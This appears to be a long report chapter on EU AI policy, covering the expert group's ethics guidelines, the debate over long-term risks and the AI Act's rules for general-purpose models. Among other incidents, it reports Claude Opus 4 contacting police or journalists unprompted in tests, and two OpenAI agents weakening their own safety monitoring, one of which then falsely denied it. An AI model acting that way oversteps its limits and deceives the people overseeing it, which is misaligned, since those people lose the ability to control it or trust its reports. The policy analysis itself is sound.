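The limit on access requests could affect the right to an explanation most directly. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site Netzpolitik, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposals would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to some drivers it had dismissed, and found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Those drivers had a union's support, which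 made it easier to bear the burden that Edwards and Veale worried about. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could argue that a driver who wants evidence for a dismissal case is not trying to protect personal data.

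## The expert group's ethics guidelines and the dispute over long-term risks

The ethics guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group wrote in 2018 and 2019 were voluntary, so people could not go to court over them as they can over the GDPR. But the group took up subjects that data protection, liability and copyright law mostly left aside, including autonomous weapons, attachment to machines and AI that might escape human control.

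The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group received more than 500 comments on the draft. It reduced its ten requirements for trustworthy AI to seven, and dropped the principle that AI should "do good" but kept the principle that it should do no harm.

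The draft also listed five "critical concerns", meaning uses of AI that might violate people's rights. Members said in a note that they had not agreed on how serious these were, and asked the public for its views.

On 14 February 2019, a date given in slides by Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, the expert group met to seek agreement on the revised text of the first two chapters, one of which contained the five concerns. OpenAI announced GPT-2 the same day. The group planned to deliver its text to the Commission five weeks later, which left little time to react.

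The group had technical knowledge. The guidelines list Jakob Uszkoreit of Google as a member, one of the eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper. According to a note in that paper, he proposed replacing the older language networks with attention, the method today's chatbots rely on. Another member was Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had co-founded a research centre on existential risks (risks to humanity's survival).

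### What became of the five concerns

| Concern in the draft | Final guidelines | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Kept, with less emphasis on consent | Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with exceptions |
| Covert AI | Kept | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Citizen scoring | Kept, and extended to private companies | The AI Act bans harmful social scoring by public bodies and companies |
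| Autonomous weapons | Kept | The AI Act exempts military systems |
| Longer-term concerns | Cut to a short paragraph and footnotes | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks |

In December 2018 the group wanted developers to assume that people had not consented to automatic identification, unless the law clearly justified it. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned uses and has applied since February 2025, depends more on who identifies people and where. Police may use live face recognition in public only for purposes such as finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. This ban does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, but the GDPR does. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning everyone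 who entered certain shops to spot people whom courts had banned.

The members' main concern about scoring was governments that rate a citizen's whole "moral personality", as many Europeans believed China was doing. They were less worried about scores for a single purpose, such as school marks, and asked for transparency and ideally a chance to opt out. But a single-purpose score led to a major scandal in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority used a program that rated applications for childcare benefit by their risk of fraud and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. An opt-out would not have worked there, since anyone planning fraud would have used it. The AI Act generally classifies systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk instead of banning them.

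The group supported Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons in both versions of its guidelines, though the draft also mentioned that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that MEPs had backed the resolution by 566 votes to 47. They were angry that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, its outline for the later AI Act, left out autonomous weapons, and asked whether the arms industry had intervened.

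The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and legislators gave this as a reason for exempting systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act. A company that sells the same navigation software to farmers and to an army must follow the Act only for its sales to farmers. The debate over weapons is therefore mainly a matter for governments and the United Nations, where the expert group's guidelines had no standing.

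### Covert AI and attachment to machines

The expert group wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, had asked in March 2018 for legal limits on misleading people about this. Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure since August 2026. For example, if a clinic's telephone assistant sounds human, its provider must design it to tell callers that it is a machine.

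In the draft, the group gave a reason for this rule that was unusual at the time. It wrote that the consequences of confusing humans with machines could include "attachment, influence, or reduction of the value of being human", and cited a code of conduct for virtual reality that Metzinger had co-written. It also worried about androids and wanted developers to examine the ethics of humanlike robots carefully. MEPs had expressed a similar worry in paragraph 3 of their 2017 resolution.

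Attachment to AI has become common, but rarely because people mistake it for a human. In a 2025 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and about a third of those users, who knew they were talking to an AI, found it at least as satisfying as talking to friends. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested at losing what some called a friend that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Most of the protesters were presumably adults with no disability, so MEPs were wrong to expect the problem mainly among children, the elderly and disabled people.

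It is harder to say whether attachment does harm. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different topics. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found in experiments that a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person. Those experiments covered periods of up to a week, and a study lasting years could find something different.

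The evidence on how companies design their products is clearer. De Freitas and colleagues also looked at 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot answered with a manipulative message, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving. Article 50 does not address such messages.

The list of questions attached to the group's final guidelines contained a better remedy than disclosure. In it, the group asked developers to check whether their system "encourages humans to develop attachment and empathy" towards it, and whether it makes clear that its social behaviour is simulated. These questions fit companion chatbots well, but no company had to answer them.

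Article 5 of the AI Act may help in extreme cases. It bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Parents would have to show that the chatbot's messages, and not the child's other problems, probably caused the harm. Loneliness is not on the list, so a lonely adult would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

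Politicians have started to look for other remedies. In November 2025 MEPs made a non-binding call for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, and in the same month Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours that they are not human. This is another disclosure rule, though the repetition may prompt a teenager to take a break. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists psychological exploitation and children's safety among the areas where participants at a meeting in Athens wanted outright limits, and puts the encouragement of self-harm first.

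### The deleted red lines

The group's sharpest internal dispute was over what nobody should be allowed to do with AI in Europe. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of defining these limits. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic face recognition and AI that operates in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable".

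This account comes from members who had lost the argument. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Companies did have a strong position, with 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 counting industry associations. Metzinger counted only four philosophers in the group.

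Part of the softening took place before the public saw any text, because the December draft already called the list "critical concerns" and invited people to suggest shortening it. Metzinger overstated the loss when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles were left. In the final guidelines, the group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if they find no ethically acceptable trade-off. But the group did not name any use to which this applied, so a company could always decide that its own trade-off was acceptable.

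Metzinger called this "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* had already used the term in 2018. In April 2019 Metzinger urged universities to take the debate out of the industry's hands (Times Higher Education, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, 2019).

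There is some evidence that the ethics guidelines delayed regulation. The expert group was also supposed to recommend laws, but Klöver and Fanta report that it interrupted this work in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. The interruption lasted about five months. Two months after publishing the guidelines, the group recommended a ban on mass scoring, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act with a list of banned uses. The ethics debate therefore did not replace regulation, and drafting and passing the Act took up most of the nearly six years between the guidelines and the first binding bans.

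Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, that realistically only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. It eventually did. In April 2020, however, he and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had published its White Paper without waiting for the group's final results and had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professors of AI ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been a "fig leaf".

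Metzinger also called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only humans can deserve trust. A government that behaves badly will do more damage with reliable AI than with unreliable AI, but people also call a bridge trustworthy when they mean it will not collapse. *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, which Avin and Belfield sent to the group from Cambridge, makes that comparison. The guidelines asked for both technical soundness and a good purpose, but "trustworthy AI" becomes misleading when a company uses it to suggest that a technically sound product must also have a good purpose.

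Metzinger criticized the guidelines but still thought they were the best text of their kind in the world. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher in the group and a co-author of the 2017 paper that disputed the right to an explanation, was more satisfied with them. In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, he calls them "a clear benchmark" for responsible development.

### The paragraph that divided the group

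The fifth concern caused even more trouble. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence described its own paragraph on long-term risks as "highly controversial" and recorded that members had not agreed on it. "All current AI is still domain-specific", the paragraph begins, and needs trained scientists and engineers to set its targets precisely. It then mentions three developments that seemed to belong to the "very distant future":

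- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI that has experiences. In a footnote the group warned that this could create a large amount of suffering, and that conscious systems might need rights.
- **Artificial moral agents**, meaning systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them. The group thought that this could make it harder to keep humans responsible.
- **Self-improving general AI**, meaning AI with broad abilities that builds a more powerful successor without supervision. In another footnote the group warned that it "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

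The argument about self-improving AI does not require the machine to be malicious. Suppose engineers train an AI system to be honest, test its honesty, and then let it design the next one. The first system decides how to train the second, and nothing guarantees that it passes on the trait exactly. After several generations, the engineers may be relying on tests they designed for a very different machine.

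The group argued that even a very unlikely event deserves attention if it would do enough harm. On average, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people causes as many deaths as an accident that is certain to kill a thousand. The weakness of this argument is that it requires a probability, and members called some of these risks "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability scientifically. That left a more modest case for research to reduce the uncertainty, which they asked for.

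The final guidelines kept only a short paragraph on long-term concerns, although Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had disappeared completely. The group still described AI as domain-specific, said that long-term concerns should be kept in mind because of their potential impact, and called for regular assessments. It moved the three developments to a footnote, noting that some consider them examples of such concerns and "many others believe these to be unrealistic". It removed the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its values.

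### For and against discussing distant risks

According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum had threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Floridi had argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, since nobody had any idea how to build one, and that fear of them was a luxury that distracted rich societies from real problems. Others who argued this way said legislators should spend their limited attention on biased software and mass surveillance, which were already hurting people.

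The expert group did not give up its half-page section on long-term risks to make room for firmer rules on face recognition, though such a trade-off is a reasonable worry in general. By Metzinger's and Pachl's accounts, the section and the rules both became weaker in the same months, partly under pressure from the same companies, and the member who fought hardest to include long-term risks had also written the red lines on present ones.

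The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his warning that the chance to control the future of AI would be gone within a few years.

Both men had already made their case in the European Parliament. Metzinger traces the proposals in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* to a lecture he gave at a seminar there on 19 October 2017. In March 2018, Parliament's technology assessment panel published chapters by four of the seminar's speakers as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* Another of the four, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, had told the seminar that it was "entirely irrational" even to imagine that superhuman AI would emerge.

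Bentley's most concrete argument, as Häggström reports it, was that a machine with 100 inputs that can each take ten values has 10<sup>100</sup> possible situations, and developers would have to test nearly all of them before anyone could trust it. Häggström replied that every engineering project relies on partial testing, and that the makers of Microsoft Word had not tested it on every possible document.

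The language model GPT-2 works with about 50,000 word pieces, so a question of only 22 pieces has more than 10<sup>100</sup> possible forms. Bentley was right that nobody can test them all, but companies released language models anyway. The impossibility of complete testing did not slow AI down, and it is now one of the main reasons people worry about AI.

Avin and Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded. They recommended measures against misuse that would be worth having whatever one believed about superintelligence, and did not comment on the long-term paragraph. One measure was red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also suggested giving customers access to an AI service without handing over the system itself, assessing risks before publishing sensitive research, and monitoring resources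 such as specialised chips.

These suggestions have held up better than anything else in the dispute. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, and less than two weeks later OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 after weighing the risk of misuse. Red teaming is now routine at the leading companies, and most of them sell access to their best models without releasing the weights. The existential-risk centre gave the most useful advice partly because it avoided the question that divided the group. But none of these measures deals with a system that improves itself inside the company that built it.

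The European Group on Ethics also addressed control. It borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about weapons and argued that humans should always remain morally responsible for what machines do. Britain's government now makes much the same demand for human control, in response to a danger that the expert group's draft guidelines had placed in the very distant future. The European Group on Ethics also feared "ethics shopping", in which companies move their AI work to countries with lower standards.

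### Long-term risks in the politics of 2026

The sentence about domain-specific AI became outdated first. Within four years of the final guidelines, the public could give ChatGPT tasks in everyday language, without an engineer having to specify a target for each task.

Moral agents also came sooner than the group expected, at least by its own definition. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 had access to a company's files and email and instructions to take initiative. When it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, which the testers had invented, it sometimes wrote to journalists or the police without asking anyone. The footnote was about responsibility, which is a problem for an employer whose software reports a crime that did not happen, even if the model's judgment came from its developer's training and so was not autonomous.

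The expert group noted in 2018 that there was no accepted theory of consciousness. There is still none, so nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious. Since August 2025 some Claude models have been able to end abusive conversations. Anthropic describes this partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. EU law does not address AI consciousness or welfare.

Of the long-term risks, loss of control has gained the most political attention. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning by AI researchers and executives that AI could cause human extinction. The preamble to the AI Act mentions models that might copy themselves or train other models, and control problems relating to "alignment with human intent". This is close to the footnote that the expert group had cut. The 2025 Code of Practice names loss of control as one of four risks that developers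 of the most capable models must always examine.

In May 2025 von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, between 2018 and 2020, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that she now expected this in 2026. Scientists criticised her for giving no good evidence for the new date, though the old one had not been much better supported.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he asks countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

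Companies already use AI to write much of the code for newer AI systems, but people still choose the goals and decide what to train. That falls short of the "unsupervised" improvement in the 2018 footnote. The amount of remaining human direction is hard to measure, because an engineer who approves a thousand changes a day is formally in charge but cannot read them all carefully.

The leading companies treat the step as risky. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, describing the wait as an experiment. Two weeks would be enough for some tests, but hardly enough to discover a subtle difference in values that shows up only after months of use.

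Sceptics remain, including Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes society, and they think AI is advancing much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Much of AI research is open-ended, so humans could stay involved in it for a long time.

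Some problems of control do not depend on self-improvement. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", ABC News, October 2026). These agents had not redesigned themselves, whereas the 2018 footnote predicted that values would drift over generations, with the reassurance that the problem did not yet apply to current systems.

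The draft was right about the kind of danger but, as far as anyone can tell in 2026, placed it much too far in the future, since "very distant" should mean more than eight years. No fully self-improving system is known to exist, and the warning may still prove exaggerated. But heads of government and AI companies are now preparing for the possibility, and following the group's call for regular assessments would have given European officials a head start. The expert group finished its work in July 2020, and the Commission had no office responsible for assessing the most capable models until it set up the AI Office in 2024.

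Under current European law, regulators would still learn of a self-improving system late, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. Before then, a laboratory could spend months using an unreleased model to build the next one. The Code of Practice also covers risks from internal use, but it is voluntary.

The term "red lines", which industry had removed from the guidelines, has also returned. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and organisations, including Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urging governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples include a ban on AI that copies or significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation. Burnham's compact, if other countries accept it, would come in 2027.

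## Regulating AI by intended use, and the late addition of general-purpose models

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* on 26 June 2019, two months after its ethics guidelines. The group moved from voluntary principles to law, proposing stricter rules for AI systems that create more risk. This idea became the core of the AI Act. To apply it, a regulator has to know what a system is for, which was easy for most systems in 2019 but is hard for a model that can do a wide range of text tasks.

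### Risk levels, from Berlin to Brussels

The group recommended precaution for the riskiest AI, meaning that authorities could act before anyone had proved harm, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that three of the group's members had founded. The group also wanted the Commission to map the EU laws that already applied to AI, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

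*The Ethics Guidelines*, a 2019 note by FERMA, a federation of risk managers' associations, reported that Commission officials meant to regulate AI cautiously and sector by sector. In July of that year, however, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days as Commission president.

By then the German government's Data Ethics Commission (2019) was working on a complete scheme, which it published in October. It proposed sorting systems into five levels by how likely they were to do harm and how bad the harm would be. The commission also took into account the market power of the company running the system, because someone turned down by a monopoly lender can't try another.

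| Potential harm | German proposal, 2019 | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| None or negligible | No special rules | No special rules |
| Some | Published risk assessment, disclosure, later checks | Disclosure only |
| Regular or significant | Possibly approval before use | Strict requirements, but most providers check their own compliance |
| Serious | Possibly a live connection that lets regulators watch the system | No equivalent |
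| Untenable | Full or partial ban | Ban on listed practices |

The German experts wanted an EU regulation covering all algorithmic systems, because they thought AI raised much the same questions as other software. A day after they published, Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, advised anyone curious about the future of AI regulation to look to Berlin. That was good advice, although the measures had become lighter by the time the idea became law.

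In February 2020, within von der Leyen's first hundred days, the Commission published a White Paper instead of proposing a law. The paper mentioned the five German risk levels but used only two, high-risk and everything else. An application would generally be high-risk if it was in a sector where serious problems were likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would not be high-risk, since a mistake in it rarely hurts anyone. Recruitment was an exception and would always be high-risk.

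### What "intended purpose" means

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban some uses of AI, set requirements for high-risk systems, require disclosure for some others, and add no duties for the rest. The proposal replaced the White Paper's test for high risk with lists. A system would be high-risk if it was a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its use was on a list that included hiring, credit, education and policing. In both cases the classification depended on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

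The Commission took the concept of intended use from product safety law, under which a manufacturer says what a product is for, checks that it is safe for that purpose and puts a CE mark on it. The Dutch company BioSemi sold equipment that records electrical activity in the brain, and a competitor argued that the equipment needed certification as a medical device. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for medical use. The same machine would have needed certification if BioSemi had sold it for diagnosing epilepsy.

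Regulation by intended use suited most of the AI that officials knew. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why systems built for one task are comparatively easy to check. The tester knows what the system should predict, can define the range of inputs it will meet, and can expect another tester to get the same result. To test software that looks for brain tumours, for example, a hospital can run it on scans with known diagnoses and count the mistakes.

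*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) mentions a tumour detector that worked well on scans from one medical centre and much worse on similar scans from another. A regulator who examined only the software, and not where and how doctors used it, would have missed the problem.

The scandals of the time also involved narrow tools. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) point to COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. It was mainly a statistical formula with about half a dozen variables, and it more often wrongly rated black defendants than white ones as likely to reoffend. Boine and Rolnick argue that such cases led policymakers to think of AI as statistical software whose dangers came from bad data and careless use.

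The Commission's definition of AI changed accordingly. In 2018 it described AI as systems that analyse their environment and act "with some degree of autonomy". By 2021 it defined AI as software that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". The 2018 wording fits the AI agents of 2026 better.

### One model with three jobs

Suppose a company sells access to a language model that its documentation describes only as processing and generating text. A supermarket uses the model in a recipe app, a start-up uses it to rank job applicants, and a website uses it to answer medical questions.

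Under the 2021 proposal, the model itself would not have been in any risk category, because its developer had not named a purpose on any list. The recipe app would at most have needed a notice telling users it was a machine. The hiring tool would have been high-risk. The medical assistant would have been high-risk if the website offered it for diagnosis, but probably not if the site described it as general information and told people to see a doctor, even if patients asked the same questions.

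The start-up would have had the most duties and few means of fulfilling them. The proposal required the provider of a high-risk system to examine the training data for possible bias, but the start-up had never seen those data. The model's developer had seen them but had no duty to examine them.

An employer could also bypass the start-up by pasting 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asking for the best five. The applicants would face the same risk as with the hiring tool, but the chatbot's provider never offered it for hiring. Under the proposal, a business that changed the purpose of a high-risk system would become its provider, but this clause did not apply because the chatbot was not high-risk.

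AI systems with a harmless purpose could also give dangerous advice. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave had a meal planner built on an OpenAI model. After customers entered household products instead of food, it suggested a drink that would have given off chlorine gas. No list of dangerous uses would have included a meal planner. The supermarket could have prevented the advice by filtering the ingredients, and OpenAI could have prevented it with a model that recognised the danger.

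### Who can test what

Responsibility is hard to assign because each company in the supply chain has different information and, as with the hiring tool, can check different things.

| | Can test | Usually cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether the model helps with dangerous tasks, repeats its training data or shows general biases | How it treats applicants for a particular job |
| Start-up | How the model ranks sample applications under the start-up's instructions | What the model learned from, and why it ranks people as it does |
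| Employer | Whom the tool recommended, and how those hired turned out | How the rejected applicants would have done, or almost anything inside the tool |

The developer can run general tests, but Wang and colleagues consider these weak evidence of how well the model does a particular job. Many consist of multiple-choice questions unlike the work people give the model. A high score in legal reasoning, for example, does not show that the model can compare two electricians.

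The start-up's tests are closer to the real task, but their results may no longer hold if the developer replaces the model. Unless the start-up's contract guarantees a fixed version for some time, the developer may do this without the start-up noticing.

A sensible law would therefore give each company duties that match what it can observe, and require the developer to pass on the information the others need. Most of the drafting from 2021 to 2023 was an attempt to divide duties this way.

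### General-purpose AI enters the drafts

General-purpose AI first appeared in the drafts as an exemption. On 29 November 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Slovenia proposed a new article on it. Slovenia then held the Council's rotating presidency and drafted the compromises between governments. Under its text, developers could put a general-purpose system on the market without falling under the Act. Anyone who used the system for a regulated purpose, such as a start-up, would become its provider and carry the whole regulatory burden.

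The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had pressed that summer for the Act to cover systems with many uses. Large technology companies wanted the duties to stay with whoever chose how a system was used. In September 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system but could serve in high-risk uses, according to a document that *Time* magazine later published. OpenAI's description was correct, and the governments were trying to solve the problem it described.

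France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and in May proposed duties for developers of general-purpose systems. The governments agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. They wanted to apply requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that others might use in high-risk ways, once the Commission had worked out the details in a later act. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. This would have given developers an incentive to add such an exclusion to their terms of use.

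The Council's drafts show that governments had seen a gap in the rules before ChatGPT's release, although Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers realised this afterwards and then added the new provisions. The release did change the politics, since by January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users and MEPs no longer needed an explanation of what a language model was.

### Parliament's version and the December deal

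On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. MEPs used the term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for models that others adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before release, whatever the model's eventual use. According to Gstrein and colleagues, Parliament wanted to look at the whole chain from model to final product so that developers would address problems such as language bias early.

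More than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault protested that the rules would damage European competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. They argued that the risk lay in the application of AI and not in the technology, which was also the principle behind the White Paper. They also had companies to protect, chiefly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. France had changed its position since its presidency.

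Negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December 2023, after talks that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. All developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and developers of the most capable models would have more. Codes would explain how to comply, and binding law would back them. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The final text drops the term "foundation model" and distinguishes general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from general-purpose systems built on them, such as ChatGPT itself. Legislators also closed the gap in the example of the 200 CVs. A business that puts a general chatbot to a high-risk use that the chatbot's provider did not intend becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

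### The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). A leading AI chip of 2022 could do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, so 10,000 of them running at that speed would reach the threshold in about 12 days. In practice it would take about a month, because chips rarely run at their peak.

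Outside estimates put GPT-3 at about a thirtieth of the threshold and GPT-4 at about twice it. The negotiators had therefore set a threshold that only one or two existing models had crossed. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

Training computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on the model's stated purpose. But it is a weak guide to what the model can do. Some newer models give better answers by computing for longer on each question, and the threshold doesn't count that computation. Wang and colleagues criticise technical measures of this kind as easy to define but often poor indicators of harm.

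The negotiators let the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it on other grounds, such as the number of business users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model is less dangerous than the threshold implies.

Besides the copyright duties, all developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested their models and give companies that build on them the information they need. The documentation duties do not apply to most free and open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

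Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, the start-up with the hiring tool generally becomes a model developer only if its further training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Training on 50,000 CVs takes far less. The start-up still has the duties that go with a high-risk system.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties in a few sentences, and the Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote it with comments from more than a thousand participants, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting. It was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

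Besides its copyright chapter, the Code has chapters on transparency and safety. The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and, unlike the White Paper, does not have developers start from a list of uses. They must always consider loss of control and whether the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale. They must decide in advance what level of each risk they will not accept, test the model against that level, usually with outside evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report when they release the model.

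For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that gives a biology student substantial help in making a known pathogen. To test for this, it would compare how far students get with and without the model. The test doesn't require knowing who will use the model later. A law based only on intended use would not cover this risk, because no user would declare making a pathogen as their purpose.

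The Code's main weakness is that developers decide for themselves what is acceptable. Officials can object, but a company with a loose standard and careful paperwork is hard to fault. Still, the company has to write down its standard before it knows the results, and the AI Office can compare it with competitors' standards.

The European Parliament's research service points out that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to official technical standards, although only such standards give a company a presumption that it complies with the Act. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

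### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus on AI

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, at first without fines. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Parliament's research service dates its adoption to 29 May 2026, but the regulation's footnotes record Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. Press reports from the time agree with the footnotes, so the research service may have confused the months. The presidents of the two institutions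 signed the text on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They will start applying to recruitment nearly eight years after the White Paper singled it out in February 2020.

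Legislators gave late standards as one of the main reasons. Without standards, a provider has to guess, for example, what "appropriate" accuracy means. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published a single AI standard, on quality management.

The delay was foreseeable. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold because they agree on what a safe lift is. A standard for fair hiring software has to specify whether men and women should have equal chances of an interview overall, or only when they are equally qualified, and these two requirements can conflict. Product safety law left such details to technical committees, which worked for lifts, but defining fairness is partly a political decision.

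Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding for high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is right that most of the requirements have not changed. But the sixteen-month delay matters to a company that would otherwise have had to comply this August, and some changes affect more than the deadlines.

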